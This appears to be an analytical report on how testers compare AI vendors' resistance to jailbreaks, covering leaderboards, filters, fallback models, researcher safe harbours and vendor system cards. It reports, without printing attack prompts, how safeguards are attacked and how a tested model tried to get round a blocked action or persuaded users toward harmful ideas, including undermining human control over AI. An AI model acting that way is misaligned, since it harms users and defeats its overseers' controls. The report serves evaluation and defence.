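Fable 5 does best under every rule. Whether Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 depends on the rule, and the two are nearly tied under the loosest ones. The judges differed in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of the replies it reviewed as harmful, while the other four judges' rates ranged from 58.3% to 66.5%. The result under a rule that requires all five to rate a reply as harmful therefore depends almost entirely on Gemini's rating.

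### New attacks every month

The leaderboard that CalypsoAI started and F5 took over reports a score instead of an ASR. The score also accounts for how much harm a successful attack could do, how sophisticated the attack had to be, and how little effort the easiest successful attack required. F5 Labs says the attack library grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month. This keeps the test relevant, but it means a model's scores from different months come from different tests.

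The clearest case came in August 2025, when CalypsoAI first had AI agents write an entire set of 10,000 attack prompts. Average scores across all the models it tested fell by 12.5%. The new prompts probably caused the drop, since it is unlikely that so many vendors weakened their models in the same month.

Smaller changes are easier to misread. Average scores fell by about 4% in April 2025 and about 6% in May. CalypsoAI acknowledged in April that its improved attacks might be part of the reason, but in May it concluded that vendors were putting performance ahead of security. An average can also rise just because a strong model has joined. In June, the average rose by about 7%, and CalypsoAI hoped that vendors were taking security more seriously. A month later, it explained that the arrival of Claude 4 Sonnet, which went straight to first place, had kept scores from dropping.

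Following individual models over several months helps. The table gives their scores on F5's leaderboard in 2026, with their ranks by score in brackets.

| Month | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 98.32 (1st) | 87.11 (10th) | 92.37 (5th) |
| June | 93.63 (1st) | 82.93 (4th) | 77.58 (5th) |
| July | 92.54 (2nd) | 82.68 (5th) | 81.13 (6th) |
| August | 97.40 (3rd) | 92.37 (7th) | 93.18 (6th) |

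All three scores fell in June and rose sharply in August. Haiku 4.5 is a dated snapshot, and Qwen3.5-397B is an open-weight model whose published files don't change, so the test most likely became harder in June and easier in August. F5 Labs' June 2026 commentary describes a new attack, which is consistent with a harder test that month. However, F5's leaderboard page describes the Qwen models' "decline" as if the models themselves had become worse.

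The August rise was even larger for models further down the list. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, went from 46.58 in July to 74.65, and Grok 4.3 went from 16.25 to 70.28. F5 Labs found Grok 4.3's successor, Grok 4.5, much weaker, with an August score of 45.20. That comparison is reasonable because both scores come from the same month. But a reader who compared Grok 4.5's August score with Grok 4.3's July score would conclude that xAI had almost tripled its score.

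F5 also uses its monthly scores to judge how stable vendors are. In F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), six dated Claude snapshots each stayed within 2.5 points over three or four months, while GPT-5 moved by 29.9 points and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro by 55.7. F5 attributes the larger swings to updates that vendors make without changing a model's name. Such updates may well be part of the reason, but a model that scores 98 also has little room to rise, and Haiku's drop of almost five points in June shows that a snapshot's score can change too.

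Keeping the attacks fixed wouldn't solve the problem, since vendors can train against them. In December 2025, F5 Labs reported that models did substantially better on public attack sets than on new variations of the same attacks. CalypsoAI had similarly found that July that a well-known attack from 2024 was losing its effect, while two of its own still worked.

### Repairing one weakness

Some changes do come from the vendor. In August 2025, FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade a user to accept harmful ideas, such as joining a terrorist group. Without any jailbreak, models that refused to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

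*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models in February. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. The newer models faced the same topics, so harder requests probably do not explain the opposite trends.

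The improvement in GPT and Claude looks like a fix for a specific weakness. On conspiracy theories and undermining human control over AI, both models still tried to persuade the user 80% to 85% of the time, down from almost always. OpenAI and Anthropic may have responded to FAR.AI's first study, but the retest can't show whether they did.

Gemini's decline is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Gemini 3 attempted persuasion on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics with reasoning set to low, but on about 25% with reasoning set to high, which is below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35%. The rate also fluctuated widely among the Gemini Pro versions that Google offered over the year, so the result depends heavily on which two are compared. However, Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found a greater tendency to manipulate than in earlier models.

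A repair can also leave the total number of successful attacks almost unchanged. Adaptive search succeeded on 76 child-safety requests against Fable 5 and 41 against Fable 5.1. Franco takes this drop as evidence that targeted repair works. But one-shot persuasion went from one success to 34 on the same requests, so the combined count fell only from 77 to 75.

### From first to third with the same model

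A vendor's rank can change solely because of its competitors. GPT-5 Nano fell from third to fourth on F5's leaderboard between October and November 2025, although its score barely changed, from 85.62 to 85.55. It fell because two new Claude models had entered above it and one older Claude model had left. F5 Labs described the GPT-5 family as "Strong but Slipping" in its November commentary, although the other two GPT-5 models' scores had risen since October.

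A tester's choice of which models to list can have the same effect. F5's May 2026 commentary gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 98.15, which would have put it second that month, but the published top ten omits the model.

New attacks and new competing models often arrive together, and the published results then don't show why a vendor's ranking changed. Suppose a tester ranks three vendors in June by attack success rate (ASR), with the lowest rate first. In July, the tester adds harder attacks and vendors B and C release new models, while vendor A changes nothing.

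| Vendor | June models, June attacks | June models, July attacks | July models, July attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% (1st) | 9% (1st) | 9% (3rd) |
| B | 8% (2nd) | 12% (2nd) | 7% (1st) |
| C | 10% (3rd) | 15% (3rd) | 8% (2nd) |

Vendor A's ASR rises by half entirely because the attacks are harder, and the vendor falls from first to third entirely because of its competitors' new models. The middle column shows this, but filling it in requires rerunning the old models on the new attacks. The tester would normally publish only the first and last columns, which make it look as if A had weakened its model.

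The middle column also changes the picture of vendor B. Any change in a published rate can be split into two parts:

*published change = effect of the new attacks + effect of the new model*

Vendor B's rate fell only from 8% to 7%. The new attacks added four points and the new model removed five, so B improved its model far more than the published results suggest.

### How to tell the causes apart

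Each cause calls for its own check.

| What may have changed | What a tester can do |
|---|---|
| The model | Run the old and new versions at the same time, with the same attacks and settings |
| The refusal policy | Send both versions the same harmless requests and count refusals |
| The filters | Retest the same snapshot and count filter blocks separately from refusals |
| The attacks | Rerun old models on the new attacks |
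| The scoring | Save all replies and have the new judge score the old ones |
| The competitors | Rank only the models that appear in both rounds |

Reruns should include at least one open-weight model on the tester's own computers, because the vendor can't cause changes in that model's score. F5 already tests several such models every month and could use them to correct the other scores. A tester also needs one set of attacks that changes to keep up with new methods and another that stays fixed and unpublished so that vendors can't train on it. F5 Labs recommends testing on unpublished attacks for the same reason.

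The model's settings also need to stay the same between rounds. In F5's June test, Grok 4.20 scored 9.18 with reasoning and 51.95 without it. Cisco found that reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to attack. If a tester switched reasoning on between two rounds, either model's result could change by more than the gap between most vendors.

Some past changes can no longer be explained because a model can only be tested while it is still available. Franco could still resolve the main doubt about Fable 5.1 by running Fable 5 against the newer attacker, if Anthropic still offers that model with the same filters. If a snapshot's result changes while the attacks, settings and judge stay the same, the likely cause is a change to the filters or the system prompt, but usually only the vendor can confirm which. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) therefore advises buyers to read each score with the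 exact model version and test date, and to retest after the vendor makes changes.

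## What can outside testers reach, and what may they publish?

Most outside testers have only the access a paying customer has, and the vendor decides which model and filters they get. Vendors work much more closely with a few bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute's report does not identify which vendors did well or badly. Buyers can therefore find results that name vendors, but these rarely come from thorough tests.

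### One name, several systems

Anthropic's apps use an older Opus model to answer some of the requests that Fable's filters block, but on the API those requests end in a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

After a switch in the apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back. On the API with fallback turned on, later requests in the conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If a filter blocks the second turn of a ten-turn attack, Opus may write nine of the ten replies. Each API reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a tester who saves that field can spot the change. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes rerouting, by monitors that sent high-risk traffic from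 GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

Filters can differ between sellers of the same model. Anthropic updated Fable's biology filter on its own services on 6 August 2026, with the update due to follow on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Until it did, customers could get different refusals from the same model depending on where they bought it.

The model behind a name can also change. A dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one version, but "chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company introduced the "chat-latest" name in May 2026 and switched it to a newer snapshot in June, August and October. Results for "chat-latest" from July and November would therefore describe different models. For OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, the model a name refers to can also depend on the customer's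 approved access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

Even in a fixed snapshot of a model, the system prompt and the reasoning level can each change how well the model resists harmful requests, as the results for Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast showed.

### Google's adjustable filters

Google's *Safety settings* lists five filters for Gemini: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Developers can turn each one off or set it to block few, some or most suspect requests and replies. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five are off by default.

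A tester who keeps the defaults therefore measures Gemini without a jailbreak filter that developers can turn on by changing a setting. This is a fair test of Gemini's default protection but not of the best protection Google offers, especially in a comparison with Claude Fable, whose filters check every request. Retesting Gemini with the filter on would show how much of its weakness in FAR.AI's ranking a developer could remove, and how many harmless requests the filter would block.

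The same setting can also mean different things on two Google services. The Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might find the second sentence more severe. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google Cloud's API filters by both probability and severity by default, while the Cloud console filters only by probability. Google Cloud's list of adjustable filters has no jailbreak category. The same page lists "off" as the default threshold for recent models but marks a medium threshold as the default in its instructions for one type of request, so testers should set the threshold themselves.

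Developers can't turn off Google's built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*. Yet in FAR.AI's July test, Google's API blocked none of the plain cyber or explosives requests before Gemini 3.1 Pro began to answer. Both can be true if these protections work mainly through the model's training or by checking its replies, but a buyer who read only Google's description might expect stronger protection.

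### Did the model refuse, or did a filter?

When a Claude filter blocks a request, the API returns a normal response labeled "refusal". If the block comes before any output, the text is empty. Anthropic uses the same label when the model itself declines, but a second field shows which filter caused a block. A tester who saves only the text can't tell a filter block from the model's own refusal. The empty replies in Franco's study of Claude models have this problem.

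When Google's filters block a request, its API returns an error with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak". A testing program might discard these errors as failed calls, which would raise the attack success rate. Suppose the filters block 60 of 100 attacks and 10 of the other 40 succeed. The rate is 10% if the tester counts the blocked attacks and 25% if the program discards them.

A provider may also block a prompt for reasons unrelated to the harmful part of the request. Anthropic blocks prompts that ask Claude to write out its internal reasoning in its answer, for example in a "scratchpad" section. A jailbreak template with such a section could therefore fail even if the request inside it were harmless. The tester would count the failure as over-refusal if the request was harmless and as resistance to jailbreaks if it was harmful.

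Filters can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but an attacker would keep it. With fallback turned on, customers see this text only if they receive the reply as the model writes it. Two testers could therefore get different success rates from the same attack on the same model because they received the replies differently.

A careful tester can see all these differences, but for a short time one of Anthropic's safeguards was hidden. Fable's system card said that the model would become less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported on his blog that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. It covered a narrow field, but a vendor could use the same method elsewhere, and a tester would struggle to tell a deliberately weakened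 answer from a poor one.

### Why a second team may get a different result

Results for commercial models go out of date. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions. The comparison was possible because OpenAI still offered both versions of each model.

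Vendors eventually withdraw old model versions, and then nobody outside those companies can repeat tests run on them. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page and OpenAI's equivalent.

| Model | Comparison that used it | Leaves the vendor's API |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Appen, first phase | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Appen, second phase; MMJailBench | 30 November 2026 |
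| GPT-5 | Appen, second phase; MMJailBench | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Appen, first phase | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cisco | 22 January 2027 |

*MMJailBench* appeared in August 2026, so other researchers had less than four months to repeat its Claude test on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available ones. Some cloud resellers set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available there longer. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It keeps the retired models' weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again.

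Outside testers still have time to rerun Fable 5, which could settle the main doubt in Franco's study, because Anthropic plans to keep the model until at least June 2027. But the biology filter has changed since the model's release.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models with images in those three days measured the effects of the fault as well as the safeguards.

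The tester's account can also affect the result. According to an OpenAI help page, an account that sends many risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests may temporarily face extra checks on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including those on other subjects. A tester sends far more harmful prompts than most attackers would, so prompts sent late in a test may face stricter safeguards than a new attacker's would. If the tester saves the harmless prompts for last, the extra checks could also raise the over-refusal rate.

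Even when nothing changes, a model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. If it gives harmful help with a request 30% of the time, and two testers each send that request once, the chance that they get the same result is only

*0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58*

Testers used to reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API. Testers of these models instead have to repeat each prompt and report how much the results vary.

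### Terms of use, suspensions and cost

Many of the tests in the preceding sections may have broken a vendor's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading vendors' terms prohibited jailbreaking and other attempts to bypass safeguards, with no clear exception for research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially, so a test that one vendor allows may break another's terms.

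Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could closely copy existing works. The team withheld most other cases to protect the researchers' identities, and its account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions with colleagues. This is good evidence that suspensions happen, but it doesn't show how often.

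Fear of suspension may also influence what researchers study. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers have an incentive to pick less offensive attacks, for example by testing text instead of more disturbing images. That may be one reason tests with images are scarce. Many researchers also prefer models they can download, because no vendor can close their account. This helps explain why so much of the evidence on how image attacks work comes from open models.

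Suspended users can sometimes appeal. Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic in 2024, but Anthropic now reports that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Few of the banned accounts are likely to have belonged to safety researchers, so these figures are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats researchers.

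A suspension can also affect a tester's colleagues. If OpenAI's monitors flag enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may cut off an entire organisation's access to the models it considers most capable in cybersecurity, apparently for seven days. An organisation can limit the suspension to one person by sending OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, so a university department that shares an account has good reason to set this up before anyone starts testing.

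Simple tests are cheap. Suppose each of *MMJailBench*'s 16,320 prompts uses 500 tokens and each reply 1,000, including any reasoning. At the September 2026 price of GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one run costs

*16,320 × (500 × $2 + 1,000 × $10) / 1,000,000 ≈ $180*

One hundred attempts at each prompt would cost about $18,000, excluding the cost of a judge or of testing other models. Cost therefore mainly limits repeated and adaptive attacks, which are the most likely to break a well-defended model. Anthropic counts blocked requests towards its rate limits. It also charges for some of them, including biology requests, to make large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before any output.

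### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that vendors promise researchers two kinds of protection. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a vendor would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers, and under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. The vendor could not decide alone who had acted in good faith.

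Under a technical safe harbour, the vendor would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they granted. Alternatively, the vendor could offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. In return, researchers would report weaknesses promptly, protect other people's data and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

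A promise not to sue can't protect researchers from criminal law. This matters particularly for image generators, because producing certain pictures is illegal in some countries even as part of a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own.

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though its exact scope remained unclear. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if third parties sue them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. These promises don't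 stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

The US government has done less. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, and the company's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne presents its own framework partly as a substitute for the guidance it requested. Researchers who study bias or harmful advice would benefit most from a clearer rule, because their work least resembles ordinary security testing.

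### What testers with privileged access find

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't have to break the vendors' terms to test their models. Davies, who leads its work on jailbreaks, says his team has worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, reporting attacks and helping to fix the flaws they exposed. The team also has time to invent new attacks, whereas FAR.AI used a fixed toolkit.

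The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. These jailbreaks worked across a range of harmful requests and produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute did find large differences in the effort needed to break models' safeguards. In the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described, the ten-minute attack was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new method. Davies says some models released at about the same time took around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours. More capable models were not reliably safer, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public contest. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much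 work a company puts into its defences.

The institute doesn't say which company's model took 30 minutes, though a buyer would want to know. It says the report is meant to show general trends, not to compare developers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several vendors to analyse a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once and that the models differed sharply, but it also doesn't name any of them.

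The same post does name DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models CAISI had separately found easier to hijack than leading American ones. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation to test them. This open access may explain the difference in treatment just as well as politics.

Outsiders can't easily tell who decides what these bodies publish. Even without a formal veto, a vendor has influence because it can stop cooperating with a body that embarrasses it. Vendors have more direct control over testers they hire. OpenAI, for example, chooses which members of its network of outside testers to commission, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

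### Should testers publish attacks that work?

Vendors restrict testing because a researcher's requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Anthropic says misuse of biology could be catastrophic, so it accepted filters that also block legitimate work in that field. Its request about publication is narrower. It asks researchers to give notice before they disclose a weakness, so that they and the company can agree on the timing, and says it fully supports their right to publish.

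Critics reply that restrictions mostly deter the wrong people, since criminals ignore terms of use while researchers who would report a weakness may decide not to look for it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI argued in a 2025 brief that vendors also fear having their products' flaws exposed. The critics are right that a legal safe harbour would place little burden on vendors, since it would protect only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. A technical safe harbour is harder to provide. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that vendors would have to tell researchers from attackers, and an account safe from suspension would be valuable to steal.

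The case for keeping the attacks themselves secret is stronger. CAISI reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Publishing an attack that breaks the best-defended model could therefore put users of other vendors' models at risk, even after the first vendor has fixed its own.

Testers can still publish scores immediately and delay or withhold the attacks. Timm and colleagues published scores for named models with shortened examples, and gave the full transcripts privately to the vendors concerned. Waiting 90 days to publish a score could make it useless to buyers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was OpenAI's flagship for only about 75 days.

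Publishing a weakness can have political consequences too. Amazon's report about Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model in June 2026, and Anthropic brought in an outside security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", and describes a wider worry that the government is creating unwritten rules for AI security research. A safe harbour from vendors would not protect researchers from these political consequences.

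### The minimum to record

A comparison needs at least the following details, along with the prompts' source, the definition of harm and the judge.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact snapshot requested and the model that wrote each reply | Names move, and a filter can pass a request to another model |
| The app, API or cloud service, and the dates of testing | Filters differ between services and change over time |
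| System prompt, reasoning level, filter settings and fallback | Each can change the result without changing the model |
| Filter blocks, errors and the model's own refusals, counted separately | A single refusal rate hides which safeguard worked |
| The account's special access, warnings and suspensions | Vendors treat trusted and flagged accounts differently |
| The number of attempts per prompt and the variation between repeats | Single attempts can give different results by chance |
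| Who paid, what access the vendor gave, and whether it could review or delay the results | Readers can judge the tester's independence |

Testers should also keep every reply, because nobody can collect more after the vendor retires the model.

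## What can be compared in the vendors' own safety reports?

A vendor's system card usually shows whether a new model did better than its predecessor on the vendor's own tests, but rarely how it compares with a competitor's model. The size of an improvement can also mislead. OpenAI, for example, tests new models partly on prompts that its attackers wrote to make older ones fail.

### Every vendor is its own baseline

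The table compares how three vendors test whether a model handles harmful requests safely.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with images | Harmful requests that combine text and images | No separate heading among the harmlessness tests in the Opus 4.5 card | Automated safety test of replies to images |
| Good result | A reply that follows OpenAI's safety policies | A harmless reply under Anthropic's usage policy | Fewer breaches of Google's safety policies |
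| Form of test | Fixed prompts, and conversations with repeated attempts | Single prompts and conversations | Automated tests in text, several languages and images |
| Over-refusal | Reported | Reported | Reported as a change |
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |

All three baselines are the vendor's own earlier models, so the comparisons are useful to existing customers moving to a newer model. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cyber-related tests of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, but also refuses more harmless ones.

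But a series of such comparisons can hide a slow decline. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 generally did as well as Opus 4.7 or better, and that Opus 5 performed "comparably" to Opus 4.8. If "comparably" allows a loss of half a point, scores could fall two points over four releases without any card reporting a decline.

Vendors do compare themselves with competitors on capability. Futurum Group's analyst commentary *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's launch page compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on dozens of tests. But the jailbreak tables in OpenAI's card list only OpenAI models. One practical reason is that OpenAI runs those tests with its classifiers off and can't switch off Anthropic's. A company also has little to gain from publishing a test it might lose.

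Google's figures are the hardest to use. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives only the changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were +0.10% for text, +0.11% across languages and −0.33% for images. Google labels both increases "non-egregious", which suggests that an increase means more breaches of policy and that only the image result improved. Yet Google concludes that the new model is better on safety overall. Without the underlying rates, readers cannot tell whether the image result fell from 1% to 0.67% or from 30% to 29.67%. A buyer reading the card would also not expect FAR.AI to have broken the same model as easily as it did.

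A model's name also doesn't always show which safeguards it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards, so a score means little without the level it was measured at. Anthropic itself mislabeled figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" two days after publication.

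### Testing a new model on attacks that broke the old one

OpenAI reports jailbreak results for the GPT-6 family as the percentage of fixed attacks each model resisted. The error ranges imply roughly 400 prompts in each category.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
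| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have almost no resistance to biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's own test, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for it that summer. OpenAI tested Sol with its filters off, using prompts that automated attackers had written to break earlier OpenAI models. FAR.AI used a general toolkit and tested Sol with OpenAI's filters on.

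Choosing prompts this way can make a new model look much safer than the old one even if it isn't. Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 prompts, 500 of them break the old model, and the tester keeps only those 500. The old model will fail nearly all of them again. An equally robust new model that fails on an unrelated 5% of prompts will resist about 475 of the 500, so the published share of attacks resisted would rise from almost zero to 95%. OpenAI doesn't say that it kept only successful attacks, and successive models share many weaknesses, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

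Astra almost certainly improved. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra also did better against attackers that adapt to each model during a conversation, which don't put the older model at the same disadvantage. The size of the improvement is much less certain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the cyber result rose from 59% to 91.5%, but the explanation for the low starting point is in the system card.

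The three GPT-6 models can be compared more fairly with each other, because the attackers wrote the prompts to use against these models' predecessors. Astra did best in every category. GPT-6 Sol beat the cheaper Luna clearly in three categories and narrowly in one, but Luna was almost eight points ahead in the cyber category. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

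OpenAI also calls Astra and GPT-6 Sol "the most robust frontier models" on its jailbreak tests, but the published results include no other vendor's models, so they don't support a ranking across vendors.

### When models reach the top of the scale

Anthropic has long reported how often its models reply harmlessly to a single harmful request. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 includes this test and a matching one with harmless requests. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on the harmful requests, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on its card, called the test saturated. With 1,000 prompts, a rate that high has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so one good model could easily outscore another by chance.

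Anthropic then added "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of safeguards, according to its February *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. It kept the standard test, and scores on it fell. Opus 4.6 scored about 99.2% and Claude Mythos Preview 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. The share of replies that were not harmless therefore rose about tenfold, from 0.22% for Opus 4.5 to 2.16% for Mythos Preview.

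These scores don't establish that Claude became ten times as dangerous, because Anthropic changed the test categories for Mythos Preview. It added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split another category in two and merged two others. One difficult new category can lower the average. For example, if the test had 15 equally weighted categories and the model scored 99.2% on 14 of them, a score of 78% on the new one would account for the entire drop from Opus 4.6. But if Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 on the revised categories, the 1.4-point gap between the two models is a fair comparison.

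Scores on the matching test of harmless requests also have little room to improve. Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% of them, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%, mostly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but in Jordan's test this was true only when filter blocks were excluded.

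OpenAI replaced its standard tests of harmful requests for the same reason. Its newer "Production Benchmarks" are difficult conversations based on real use, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This leaves room for newer models to score higher, but as with the jailbreak prompts, a new model starts with an advantage because OpenAI chose cases that older models failed.

Models can quickly reach near-perfect scores on replacement tests. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests that recent models had saturated. It had introduced new automated tests with GPT-5.6, and Astra has already reached 99.99% on the part that covers users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

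The image test has lasted longer. OpenAI introduced it with ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and still used it for GPT-6. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for some older models:

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Illicit content | Attack planning | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
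| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| o3 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

Appen found that flat refusals nearly disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but OpenAI's measure doesn't capture that change, since the two models look similar in most columns. It does detect some differences between other models. GPT-6 Sol and Luna improved significantly on erotic content, and Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse on hate, but that drop could be due to chance.

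OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its cards, because its policies, graders and prompts change. For example, OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked action 5% of the time in testing. Nineteen days later, after slightly updating the tests, it reported 7.3% in an appendix to the same card.

### Two scores of 99.8%

GPT-6 Astra replied safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests in OpenAI's test, and Claude Opus 4.5 replied harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests in Anthropic's. These are different tests, though a buyer might take the similar figures to mean that the models are equally safe.

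The figures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports measure different things. OpenAI's covers one subject and comes from synthetic prompts, attacks by testers and real use, while Anthropic's is an average over many subjects. The companies also judged the replies by different policies and released their models about ten months apart.

The choice of prompts alone can affect scores more than any difference between good models. On the same severe biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely 94.3% of the time, but it resisted only 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks. Cisco measured an attack success rate of 2.19% for Opus 4.5 on single prompts, about ten times the 0.22% implied by Anthropic's test. Both vendors' figures could be correct. Comparing Astra with Opus 4.5 would require sending both models the same prompts and using the same judge.

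### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

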